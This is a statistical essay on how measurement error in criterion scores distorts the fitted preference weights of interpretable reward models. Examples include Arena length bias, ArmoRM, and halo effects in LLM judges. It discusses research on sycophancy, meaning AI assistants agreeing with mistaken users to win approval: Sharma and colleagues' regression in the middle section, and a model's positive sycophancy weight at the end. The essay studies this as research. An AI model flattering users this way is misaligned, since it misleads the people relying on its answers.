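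$$w = \frac{\lambda\beta}{\sqrt{1 + \beta^2(1-\lambda)\,\text{Var}(x)}}.$$

For the logistic model, a good approximation multiplies $\beta^2$ by a constant $c^2 \approx 0.35$. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) has denominators of this form for a different problem, a trial regression that leaves out a relevant variable. The same algebra applies here because the part of the true difference that the scores miss acts like an omitted variable.

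The additional shrinkage is small for most weights. With a reliability of 0.5 and a variance of 1, an underlying weight of 0.5 becomes 0.245, instead of the 0.25 that reliability alone would give. A weight of 2 becomes about 0.77 instead of 1. This pattern fits a result by Kuha, cited in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, that reliability is approximately the right factor for a logistic regression when the effect is small to moderate or the error is small.

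*Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (2016) used simulations with logistic weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 to test regression calibration, a correction that replaces each noisy value with the best estimate of the true one. At a weight of 2 and a reliability of 0.5, the corrected estimates were still too low. *Covariate Measurement Error in Logistic Regression* (Stefanski and Carroll, 1985) established that in logistic regression, too, the bias in the uncorrected weight does not fade as the sample grows.

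With several criteria, the noise from all of them enters the same denominator. If criteria A and B from the table above are score differences in a logistic model, their raw weights are roughly 0.27 and 0.32, compared with 0.30 and 0.36 in the linear case, a further drop of about 10% for both. Moving from ratings to choices therefore shrinks a model's weights overall, but the ratio between the weights of two uncorrelated criteria still depends on their reliabilities.

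The amount of attenuation varies with the data. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) reports a fairly mild case, in which estimates that used noisy category weights as a proxy for users' underlying preferences recovered 81% to 88% of the effect. The paper proposes dividing the log-odds coefficient by the reliability to correct for this, but notes that the correction is a first-order approximation and may overcorrect when outcomes are strongly non-linear.

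### Errors in the preference labels

Annotators also make mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button or stopping reading halfway through. Random error in a numerical rating does not bias the slope, but random flips in a two-way choice shrink the weights because they pull every probability towards a half.

Suppose that a share $e$ of the labels flip at random, whichever response was better, and let $P$ be the probability that the annotator truly prefers A. The probability that the dataset records A as the winner is

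$$P_{\text{recorded}} = e + (1 - 2e)P.$$

This formula is a special case of the one for misclassified outcomes in *BOOME*, which describes software for analysing error-prone medical data. It implies that the recorded probability is only $(1 - 2e)$ times as far from a half as the true one. With 10% of labels flipped ($e = 0.1$), a true preference of 70% is recorded as 66%.

For closely matched responses, the weights shrink by about the same factor of $1 - 2e$, or 0.8 in this example. They shrink more for lopsided pairs, because no response can appear to win more than 90% of the time. The shrinkage depends on the total reward gap, not on which criterion produced it, so all the weights shrink roughly alike. With perfect scores and 10% flipped labels, criteria A and B would get weights of about 0.8 and 0.32, or slightly less, and their ratio would remain 2.5.

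Careless annotators are therefore a poor explanation for coherence getting a tenth of the weight of correctness, but random error in the coherence scores could explain it. This holds only if the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the content of the responses. If annotators often pick the wrong answer because they can't check facts, their mistakes will lower the weight of correctness in particular.

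### A regression on 15,000 pairs

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) fitted preference weights to machine-made labels for 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. They used this regression to help answer whether human feedback teaches AI assistants sycophancy, which means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is mistaken.

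For each pair, Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more authoritative, funnier, or more in agreement with the user's beliefs. They coded each answer as +1 or −1, or as 0 when the two responses were similar. Because GPT-4 compared the responses directly, instead of scoring each one separately and subtracting, the reliability that matters is that of the comparison. They then used logistic regression to predict the human choices from these labels.

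The regression correctly predicted the preferred response in 71.3% of held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. A single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also raised that probability.

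The appendix acknowledges that GPT-4's labels may contain errors but dismisses the problem "because we analyze a large dataset". This is a mistake for random errors, because a larger dataset reduces chance variation but not attenuation, which would be the same with 15 million pairs. Chance variation is already small here. A change of 6 percentage points from an even choice corresponds to a weight of about 0.24, and the standard error would be around 0.02 for a feature that separates the responses in half of the pairs.

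The sample size therefore can't rule out that GPT-4 judged some features much better than others. Suppose two features each have an underlying weight of 0.3, worth 7.4 points. Every pair differs on both, and each response is equally likely to be the one with more of the feature. If GPT-4 picks the wrong response 5% of the time for one feature and 30% of the time for the other, the weights are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.4, and the apparent effects are 6.7 and 3.0 points. (Errors in labels of +1 and −1 aren't strictly classical, since a mistaken +1 can only be too high, but they shrink the weight in much the same way.) Truthfulness is probably harder to label than agreement with a stated opinion, because GPT-4 had to know the facts to judge truthfulness but could judge agreement from the conversation alone. If so, the regression understates the weight of truthfulness relative to agreement. Sharma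 and colleagues checked labels by hand and found that GPT-4 did the task well, but they give no error rates by feature.

Randomly flipped human preference labels are less of a concern for the ranking, because they shrink every effect in the same proportion. If 10% of the labels were flipped, a measured effect of 6 points would correspond to a true effect of 7.5 points.

The regression was also regularised with a Laplace prior with a scale of 0.01, which represents a strong initial expectation that each weight is close to zero and works much like an L1 penalty. For an uncorrelated feature that separates the responses in half of the 15,000 pairs, the prior reduces the weight by roughly 0.05, or a little over one percentage point. If the feature separates them in only a tenth of the pairs, the reduction can be about 0.27, which is more than the largest weight in the model. So a quality that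 is rarely relevant, as humour may well be, could matter a good deal to people when it comes up and still show almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues chose the scale for its accuracy on held-out pairs, which does not guarantee accurate weights.

They also ran two sensitivity analyses. In one, they refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time. The weights were fairly stable, whereas unstable weights would have suggested too little data or features that overlap too much to separate. But GPT-4's error rate for a given feature should be about the same in every subset, so the weight would shrink by the same factor in all six fits. One would therefore expect stable weights with or without attenuation.

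In the other analysis, they hid one feature at a time and refitted the model on the rest, to see how sensitive the results were to unobserved factors. Hiding a feature is equivalent to measuring it with zero reliability, so this gives some idea of how far poor measurement of one feature could distort the weights of the others. The individual effects changed somewhat, but the broad pattern held. Agreement with the user stayed near the top, although authoritativeness was more predictive in some conditions. The analysis can't detect noise in a feature's own labels, because every fit that includes the feature uses the same noisy labels.

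The finding that annotators tend to prefer agreement is more secure than the ranking of features. Random errors in the agreement labels would make the effect of agreement look too small, so they don't undermine the claim that agreement has an effect, unless it is a proxy for some other feature that GPT-4 labelled badly. The ranking requires the stronger assumption that GPT-4 was about equally reliable on every feature.

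The most relevant check, reported in one sentence of the appendix, found qualitatively similar results when Claude 2 produced the labels. Claude 2 makes different mistakes from GPT-4, so an odd ranking caused by GPT-4's particular weaknesses might have changed. But if both models were bad at judging truthfulness, its weight would have been too small with either set of labels. Comparing the two sets pair by pair would be more informative, because if GPT-4 and Claude 2 often disagreed on a feature, at least one of them labelled it unreliably.

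## How weight moves to correlated criteria

Random error in one criterion's score lowers that criterion's weight and moves part of the lost weight to correlated criteria, so a large weight can be as misleading as a small one. Any weight that truthfulness lost in Sharma and colleagues' regression may have gone partly to other features. If true answers also tend to sound authoritative, annotators who reward truth will seem to reward an authoritative tone.

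### The formula for several criteria

Suppose again that annotators rate each response. Write $\Sigma_x$ for the covariance matrix of the true criterion values, a square table with the variance of each criterion on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Write $\Sigma_u$ for the same table of the errors, and $\beta$ for the list of underlying weights. In a large sample, the fitted weights tend to

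$$w = (\Sigma_x + \Sigma_u)^{-1}\,\Sigma_x\,\beta.$$

The product $\Sigma_x\beta$ gives the covariance of each score with the rating. For length, this is the variance of length times the weight on length, plus the covariance of length and correctness times the weight on correctness, plus a similar term for each other criterion. Classical errors don't change these covariances because they are uncorrelated with the rating.

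The sum $\Sigma_x + \Sigma_u$ is the covariance matrix of the measured scores, and multiplying by its inverse separates the overlapping effects into one weight per criterion. If the scores had no measurement error, the inverse would cancel $\Sigma_x$ and leave $\beta$. Measurement error prevents this cancellation because it makes the criteria look less correlated than they are, so the regression removes too little of the overlap. With a single criterion, the formula reduces to the reliability times the underlying weight.

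In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use an expression of this kind to measure how much a reward model relies on features such as length. They point out that the result depends on the set of responses as well as on the model. Weight that moves because of noise also depends on both. If longer answers are more often correct in one dataset but not in another, annotators with the same preferences can produce a large length weight in the first and none in the second.

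### A noisy score next to an exact one

Suppose the regression has two inputs: a correctness score with random error, and length, which a program counts exactly. Let $x_1$ be true correctness and $x_2$ be length, both in standard deviations from the average, and let $r$ be their correlation. The correctness score is $s = x_1 + u$, where $u$ is the random error. If the score's reliability is $\lambda$, then $u$ has variance $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$.

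Length alone says something about correctness, since a response of length $x_2$ has an expected correctness of $r x_2$. Among responses of the same length, correctness still varies, with a variance of $1 - r^2$. The error varies as much as before, so within such a group the reliability of the correctness score is

$$a = \frac{1-r^2}{(1-r^2) + (1-\lambda)/\lambda} = \frac{\lambda(1-r^2)}{1-\lambda r^2}.$$

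This is lower than $\lambda$ whenever the two criteria are correlated, because holding length fixed removes some of the true differences in correctness but none of the noise.

The best linear estimate of a response's correctness is a weighted average of its score and the value that its length suggests:

$$\hat{x}_1 = a\,s + (1-a)\,r x_2.$$

The noisier the score, the more this estimate depends on length. Annotators react to true correctness, but the regression has only the estimate to work with, so it divides the weight of correctness in the same proportions:

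$$w_1 = a\beta_1, \qquad w_2 = \beta_2 + r(1-a)\beta_1.$$

With a reliability of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, $a$ is 0.39. If correctness has an underlying weight of 1 and length a weight of 0, the fitted weights are 0.39 and 0.37. Length seems to matter almost as much as correctness, although the annotators don't care about it. If they mildly dislike length, with an underlying weight of −0.3, its fitted weight is about +0.07, which has the wrong sign. If the correlation is −0.6 instead and the annotators are indifferent to length, its fitted weight is −0.37, which would look like a strong dislike.

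The weight moves to the criteria with the most accurate scores. If length were scored as noisily as correctness, with a reliability of 0.5, the fitted weights in the first example would be 0.45 for correctness and 0.16 for length. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) notes that its regression on language models' choices may similarly move weight from a feature to correlated features that are more predictive.

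A wrong sign stays wrong when the data are choices instead of ratings, since the extra shrinkage is about the same for every weight.

### Controlling for quality

Researchers often add a quality score to a regression to test whether another feature matters in its own right. In the example, leaving out correctness would give length a spurious weight of $r\beta_1 = 0.6$. A perfect correctness score would remove all of that weight, but the score with a reliability of 0.5 removes only 39% of it and leaves 0.37. In general, the control removes the share $a$ of the spurious weight. Epidemiologists call the remainder residual confounding. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns that authors often write that they "controlled for" a variable when they did not.

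*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and neither causes the other. In one simulation of 120 days, their correlation was 0.49, and it fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. When Westfall and Yarkoni controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the correlation was 0.33 and was still statistically significant. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths beyond the effect of heat.

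When a control variable is measured with error, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% can credit a feature with the control's effect more than 5% of the time. In one set of calculations, the rate was 9% with 300 observations, true correlations of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.8. With 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2, it was 25%, and lowering the reliability to 0.4 raised it to 76%. Larger samples increase the rate because they make it easier to detect the small association that remains after controlling for the variable. Preference datasets are often as large as the second example, so a "highly significant" length weight is weak evidence that length matters apart from quality.

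These calculations assume that both variables are equally noisy. False alarms then become less common when reliability is very low, because neither variable predicts much. This doesn't happen with length, which is counted exactly, so its spurious weight keeps growing towards $r\beta_1$ as the quality score gets noisier.

A related mistake is to count one quality as two. If two noisy scores, such as "easy to read" and "easy to understand", measure the same thing, each contains information that the other has lost to noise, so both get a positive weight. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with reliabilities of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 300 observations, both weights would be statistically significant more than 65% of the time. They found the same pattern in data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. For extraversion, conscientiousness and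 openness, the two questionnaires' versions of a trait often appeared to predict behaviour separately in ordinary regressions, but almost never did in a model that allowed for measurement error.

Controlling for a correlated variable can also make a feature's estimated effect too small. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports the effect of each discovered feature after controlling for the difference in word count. If a feature's activations are a noisy measure of thoroughness, for example, word count picks up part of the effect of thoroughness, and the feature looks less important than it would from attenuation alone.

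### Length and style in arena leaderboards

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. Its leaderboard ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an extended version with weights for length and for three kinds of formatting. Each feature enters as the difference between the two answers divided by their total, and then normalised. These are the weights with different sets of features in the regression:

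| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

One unit of length difference raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while the formatting features hardly matter once length is in the regression. The weight of lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added, which suggests that most of their apparent effect came from lists appearing in longer answers. The exact count of length made it possible to separate the two effects. With a noisy rating of length that removed only half of the overlap, lists would have kept a weight of about 0.07.

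Length could be getting weight from quality in the same way, because this regression controls for quality only through one strength coefficient per model, which is the same for the model's best answer and its worst. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, had a language model score the accuracy of 257,568 Arena answers and found that differences between models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variance. Some of the other 91% comes from judge error or from prompt difficulty, which affects both answers to a prompt. But a model's average strength is still a poor control for the quality of a particular answer. LMSYS acknowledges that length may be correlated with substantive quality in ways its analysis does not capture.

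A follow-up by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, gives length almost the same weight, 0.238. It also includes the tone of the answer, as labelled by a language model. The largest tone weight in absolute terms is −0.043, for a negative tone. Labelling errors may have shrunk the tone weights, but length has no such errors because a program counts the tokens.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard with a more suspicious weight, the one on loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. In the regression, answers that took longer to load also did better. Hardly anyone likes waiting, so the underlying weight of loading time should be zero or negative. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, or that the regression omits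 a confounder. If slower answers were better in ways the regression did not measure, this could be a real case of the wrong sign in the example above.

### How much of the length effect could noise produce?

Fradkin and colleagues' preference model is more informative because it includes both length and an accuracy score for each answer. They fitted it to 115,396 Arena votes, with further terms for formatting, tone and which model wrote the answer. Length has a weight of 0.39 per standard deviation, so an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one wins 60% of the time. Accuracy scores run from 0 to 10, and each score below 10 has its own estimated penalty. The penalty is 0.29 for a score of 7, 1.3 for a score of 3, and 5.2 for a score of 0. Weighted by how often each score occurs, the penalties have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a typical difference in judged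 accuracy has about twice the effect of a typical difference in length.

A rough calculation can treat the accuracy term as one linear score with a standardised weight $W$ of 0.8. Let $\lambda$ now be the reliability of the *difference* in accuracy between two answers, and $r_s$ the correlation between that measured difference and the difference in length. Rearranging the two-criterion formula, the part of length's weight that comes from noise in the accuracy score is

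$$W\,\frac{r_s(1-\lambda)}{\lambda - r_s^2}.$$

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend trying a range of reliabilities when the true one is unknown, and the correlation needs the same treatment:

| Reliability of the accuracy difference | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

In the bottom right cell, noise produces more than all of the 0.39 weight, and people would actually prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers. In most of the other cells, noise produces less than half of the weight.

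The middle row is probably the most realistic. When Fradkin and colleagues had a second language model score a sample of the answers, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.76. If the two judges were equally good and made unrelated errors, that would be the reliability of a single score. With that reliability and a correlation of 0.4 between the scores within a pair, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.6. The bottom row is also possible, because the judges put the two answers in the same order, counting ties, in only 58% of the votes.

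The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to length. Fradkin and colleagues found no significant relation between length and whether the two judges disagreed about an answer's accuracy band. That is reassuring, but comparing the judges can't reveal a bias they share. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a paper on answering questions about code, language models' scores minus human scores had a correlation of 0.18 with answer length, so the models' scores were relatively high for long answers. A bias like this would make the weight of length too small, because among answers with the same score, the long ones would be worse and users would mark them down.

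The correlation between accuracy and length could even be negative. A long answer contains more claims that could be wrong, whereas the one-character answer "3" to a question about the cube root of 27 got a perfect score. If the correlation is negative, noise in the accuracy score would hide part of the preference for length.

Noisy accuracy scores therefore probably explain less than half of the length effect. Quality that the judge did not score is a bigger concern. Fradkin and colleagues told the judge to ignore helpfulness, so an accurate answer to half the question can score as well as an accurate answer to all of it. If thoroughness had a weight of 0.5 per standard deviation and a correlation of 0.6 with length, leaving it out would add 0.30 to the weight on length, about three-quarters of that weight's total.

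With judged accuracy and style held fixed, the fitted model still gives a language model about 0.12 more for every ten points on an index of benchmark scores. This may be because users notice merits in the stronger models' answers that the judge's accuracy score misses, although Fradkin and colleagues caution that these models may also differ in other ways, such as how much training in conversation they have had.

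### The case that people do prefer length

None of this rules out a real preference for longer answers. Some of the best evidence for one is in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyses the PRISM dataset. In PRISM, 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Of the 12 features measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. Later in the conversations, participants compared two answers from the same model, and length still added 1.84 points, so the effect is not only due to better models writing more.

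These figures are open to the same objection as the Arena weights. The regression used text-based proxies for quality, and several were poor. For example, with the other features held fixed, the density of numbers and names in an answer had almost no association with how factual people found it, while length had a clearer association. With controls this weak, the coefficient on length could reflect a good deal of perceived quality.

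A simple text search of the participants' written comments found that 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at least once, and 7% asked for shorter ones. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and this held when Chen, Zheng and Zhu counted only requests from earlier conversations. Noise in the quality measures would inflate the weight of length for nearly everyone, and there is no obvious reason it would do so less for people who ask for brevity. At least some of the variation in the length weights therefore reflects what people want, although the average weight could still be too high.

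People's preference for length also depends on what they are reading. Half of the PRISM answers had 57 words or fewer, and many readers would want more. In the Arena data, Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter answers, and that the advantage of an answer one standard deviation longer rises from 60% to 66% for some kinds of prompt. In HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra found that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, so length could have decided only a few of those choices.

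"More detailed" is ambiguous, since a person who asks for more detail may want the information and only put up with the extra words. When length and substance overlap almost completely, no regression can separate their effects on people's choices. In the pairs that *JudgmentBench* (2026) used, the answer designed to be better was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. Returning annotators then judged the pairs again with the length difference reversed, but the researchers note that rewriting an answer to a word count may also change its quality. An experiment on length has to change the number of words without changing the substance, which is difficult when the extra words add useful information.

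## Errors that are not random noise

The formulas for shrinkage and the movement of weight assume classical error, which is unrelated to the true value, the other scores and the preference. But in most interpretable reward models, a language model produces the criterion scores, and its errors tend to follow patterns. Depending on the pattern, a fitted weight can be about right, too large or of the wrong sign, or it can reflect a quality other than the one it is named after.

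### Scores that are predictions

Some developers train a model to predict human ratings by minimising squared error, the square of the distance between prediction and rating. Suppose many responses look alike to the model, and raters gave half of them a 2 for coherence and the other half a 4. Predicting 3 for all of them gives the smallest squared error. An ideal model of this kind therefore outputs the average rating of all the responses that look alike to it. Random mistakes by the raters do little harm, because they average out in training. If $s$ is the prediction and $x$ is the true coherence, then

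$$x = s + v,$$

where $v$ averages zero whatever the prediction is.

With classical error, the scores scatter around the true value. Here the true values scatter around the score. This is the Berkson error mentioned earlier, and Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, give the example of health researchers who assign every worker the average exposure of their occupation. Substituting the equation into the annotator's rating gives

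$$y = \beta x + \varepsilon = \beta s + (\beta v + \varepsilon),$$

so the slope of the rating on the prediction is $\beta$, as long as $v$ and $\varepsilon$ are unrelated to $s$.

Swapping the scores and the true values in the earlier example with four responses shows the difference. The predictions are now 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the true values are 2, 0, 0 and −2. If the ratings equal the true values, the average rating is 1 when the prediction is 1 and −1 when the prediction is −1, so the slope is 1. Before the swap, it was 0.5.

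Classical error in the rating does not bias the slope, but Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, found that the slope is biased towards zero when the outcome is an optimal prediction. To save money, a developer might replace people's overall ratings with a model's predictions of them. This can shrink the weights even if every criterion score is perfect.

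Standardising the scores removes much of the advantage of Berkson error. Predictions vary less than the true values, so one standard deviation of the prediction is a smaller change in coherence than one standard deviation of the true values. If the predictions capture a quarter of the variance in true coherence, the standardised weight is half what it would be with perfect scores. Classical error with a reliability of 0.25 has the same effect on a standardised weight. A reader who compares standardised weights can still mistake a badly predicted criterion for an unimportant one.

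When the data are choices, the raw weight is also slightly too small. *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) notes that logistic regression with Berkson error is only approximately consistent, so a small bias remains however large the sample is. The part of coherence that the prediction misses makes the choices less predictable, as in the earlier formula for choices. If the true difference has a variance of 1 and the predictions capture half of it, an underlying weight of 1 becomes about 0.92, compared with 0.46 under classical error with a reliability of 0.5. As before, the shrinkage from less predictable choices leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged.

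### When a predicted score keeps the right weight

These results hold only if the predictions equal the right averages on the responses used to fit the weights, which training with squared error does not guarantee. An overfitted model's predictions are too spread out, which lowers the weight, and a heavily regularised model's predictions are too close together, which raises it. *Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning* describes a common pattern in which models predict too high for low true values and too low for high ones. Even an ideal predictor does this, so the pattern alone does not indicate a problem with the model.

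A better check is to regress human ratings of new responses on the predictions, which should give a slope of 1. For a head fitted to preference pairs, the check should use differences between two responses to the same prompt. A model could predict correctness well across prompts from how hard each question is, but still compare two answers to the same question poorly. If the predicted differences are on average twice as large as the real ones, the weight is half what it should be.

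The error $v$ must also be unrelated to the other inputs of the head. Suppose the correctness predictions ignore length, and longer answers are more often correct. If the head includes length as a separate input, length will get some of the weight that belongs to correctness. This problem disappears when one linear regression predicts every criterion from the same hidden state on the same responses. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every number in the hidden state, and the other criteria's predictions are weighted sums of those numbers.

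The hardest condition to meet is that the information used to make the predictions must tell us nothing about the preference beyond what the criteria do. Boe and colleagues illustrate this with data on diet and high blood pressure. They predicted each person's potassium intake from self-reported diet and other facts, including whether the person took supplements, and then related the prediction to blood pressure. When both regressions included supplement use, 20% more potassium went with 24% lower odds of high blood pressure. When the second regression left it out, the odds were only 10% lower. For a reward model, the equivalent precaution would be to add the whole hidden state to the head's inputs, but the head would then no longer be interpretable.

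### What ArmoRM's weights can show

ArmoRM meets some of these conditions. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings from a frozen language model's hidden state by minimising squared error. The ratings came from eight datasets, so a prediction that is right on average for one dataset may be too high or too low on another. The researchers then trained the gating network, which sets the weights for each prompt, on ten datasets of preference pairs.

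The frozen model had already been trained as an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, so its hidden state must contain a good deal about which responses people prefer, and the predicted ratings can use that information. If coherent responses in the training data also tended to be better in other ways, signs of general quality will raise the predicted coherence. Those signs also predict preference for reasons unrelated to coherence, so coherence could get too much weight.

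The gating network cannot output a negative weight, so a quality that annotators dislike gets a weight near zero, the same as one they don't care about. The weights also have to sum to 1, so if a prompt makes safety more important, the weights of the other objectives must fall, even if annotators care about them as much as before. A separate scaling factor determines how predictable the choices are overall.

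Most of the objectives were highly correlated with verbosity, and non-negative weights cannot cancel a bias towards long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted each predicted rating $r_i$ by subtracting a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ (a multiplier here, not a reliability) so that the adjusted rating had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. With gate weights $g_i$, the total reward becomes

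$$R = \sum_i g_i r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i \lambda_i\Big) r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

Suppose helpfulness and truthfulness each have a weight of 0.5, with multipliers of 0.6 and 0.2. The reward then contains −0.4 times the verbosity rating. This coefficient comes from correlations among ratings in UltraFeedback, not from choices between responses, so it isn't evidence that people dislike long answers. If longer answers in UltraFeedback were more helpful, the adjustment also removed some of the credit they deserved.

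ArmoRM's weights can still describe what the model rewards, since they show how much each adjusted rating adds to the total for a given prompt. Wang and colleagues give the example of a reward that comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length, which would reveal a bias towards long answers. That bias can be spotted without assuming anything about what annotators value, but inferring their values would require weights that can be negative, scores without the verbosity adjustment, and a check that the model's predictions match the preference data.

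An exact breakdown of a reward is also different from a causal account of it. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) split ArmoRM's reward into contributions from each layer and compared them with the effect of swapping that layer's activity between a preferred and a rejected response. Over about 695 pairs, the average rank correlation between the two was −0.03. Nadaf's default analysis averages the directions of the 19 objectives, because ArmoRM's gating leaves it with no single reward direction. The result concerns layers, not named criteria, but it is a reason not to assume that the largest term in a sum has the largest effect.

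### One impression behind several scores

A grader who likes an essay may give it high marks for grammar, structure and argument alike. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It probably helps explain why helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2. The standard correction for random error raises that correlation above 1, which is impossible.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in 12 language models. Each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on the exam's five official competencies. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The parts of a judge's scores that this model didn't explain rose and fell together across competencies, which is the halo effect. The effect fell by half when the judges scored each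 competency in a separate call. This supports the advice in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) to judge one criterion at a time.

Using human raters does not solve the problem. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the language models had at least as much halo as trained human raters, but a comparison using the same scoring instruments found no credible difference. A model trained on human ratings will also learn any halo that depends on the text, because only errors unrelated to the text average out.

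Halo affects weights differently from independent noise. Suppose correctness has an underlying weight of 1.0 and coherence one of 0.4, their true values have a correlation of 0.6, and both scores have a reliability of 0.5. The formula for several criteria gives these weights in a regression on ratings:

| Correlation between the two errors | Weight of correctness | Weight of coherence | Coherence as a share of correctness |
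|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 14% |

In the first row, coherence looks more important than it is because it picks up weight from correctness. Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the grader tends to overrate both qualities at once, a high coherence score suggests that the correctness score is too high, and the regression corrects for this by lowering the weight on coherence. At an error correlation of 0.6, which equals the correlation between the true values, the two effects cancel. Both weights are then half their underlying values, so their ratio is correct.

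With more halo than that, coherence looks less important than it is. In the last row, its weight is about a seventh of that of correctness instead of two-fifths. If annotators did not care about coherence at all, its weight in that row would be −0.17, as if they disliked it.

### Scores that depend on length

A judge's error can also depend on another variable in the regression. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe Bridge, a statistical model in which a language model's judgement is the human judgement, rescaled, plus an amount for each of several features of the response. They fitted it to six judges, using 2,780 human-rated responses from the benchmark BigGen Bench and 5,000 queries from Chatbot Arena. On both datasets, all six judges gave longer responses lower scores than people did, with the other features held fixed. On Chatbot Arena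 they also gave less credit for creativity and more for bold text.

Suppose people care about quality but not length, and the quality score is too low by 0.4 for every standard deviation of length $L$. Then $s = x - 0.4L$, so the true quality is $x = s + 0.4L$. If quality has an underlying weight of 1, the regression gives the score a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.4. The quality weight is correct, but the length weight comes entirely from the bias in the score, which contains no random error.

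A judge with this bias could therefore account for part of the length weight that Fradkin and colleagues found in Arena votes. In DeepRepoQA, the bias was in the opposite direction. The direction evidently depends on the judge and the task, so researchers need to measure it for the scorer they use.

Bridge measures judges against people, who can also be wrong. The length gap could arise because the judges undervalue thorough answers or because people are too impressed by long ones. Maia Polo and colleagues also point out that they did not alter the responses, so their estimates are associations, not causal effects. They found no significant gaps on technical questions, though that sample was smaller. The six judges had similar biases, so two of them can agree on a wrong score.

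### When the same model scores and chooses

If the error in a score is related to the preference itself, the single-criterion formula gains a term:

$$w = \lambda\beta + \frac{\text{Cov}(u, \varepsilon)}{\text{Var}(s)}.$$

As before, $u$ is the error in the score and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the preference that the criterion does not explain. If the underlying weight is 0.2, the reliability is 0.5 and the score variance is 2, random error alone would reduce the estimated weight to 0.1. If $u$ and $\varepsilon$ also have a covariance of 0.4, the estimated weight becomes 0.3, which is larger than the 0.2 that perfect measurement would give.

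*Writing a discussion section*, an article on interpreting medical studies, gives a similar example. People with lung cancer may report symptoms of depression that they don't have, perhaps to express a need for care. If healthy people do this less often, depression will seem more closely linked to lung cancer than it is.

This kind of sharing is a particular risk when one model both scores the criteria and supplies the preferences. Gaebler and colleagues did this with three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and fitted a separate reward for each. Each model scored a set of candidate responses on the 89 items. It then read the whole constitution and ranked the responses by repeatedly picking the best of those left.

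Suppose the model overrates responses with a confident tone. It may score a confident response too high on accuracy and also rank it too high, which inflates the weight on accuracy. On an item that measures a fault, it may score the same response too low and rank it too high, which makes the item's weight more negative. Both errors push the weights in the direction that the constitution recommends, so the fitted reward could make a model appear to follow the constitution more closely than it does.

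The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on the sycophancy item was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An overly favourable impression would have pushed the weight down, so it is a poor explanation for Gemma's positive weight, but it could have produced or exaggerated GPT-OSS's negative one. Qwen's weight could be near zero because sycophancy did not affect Qwen's preferences, because the scores were noisy, or because a shared error cancelled a real preference for sycophancy.

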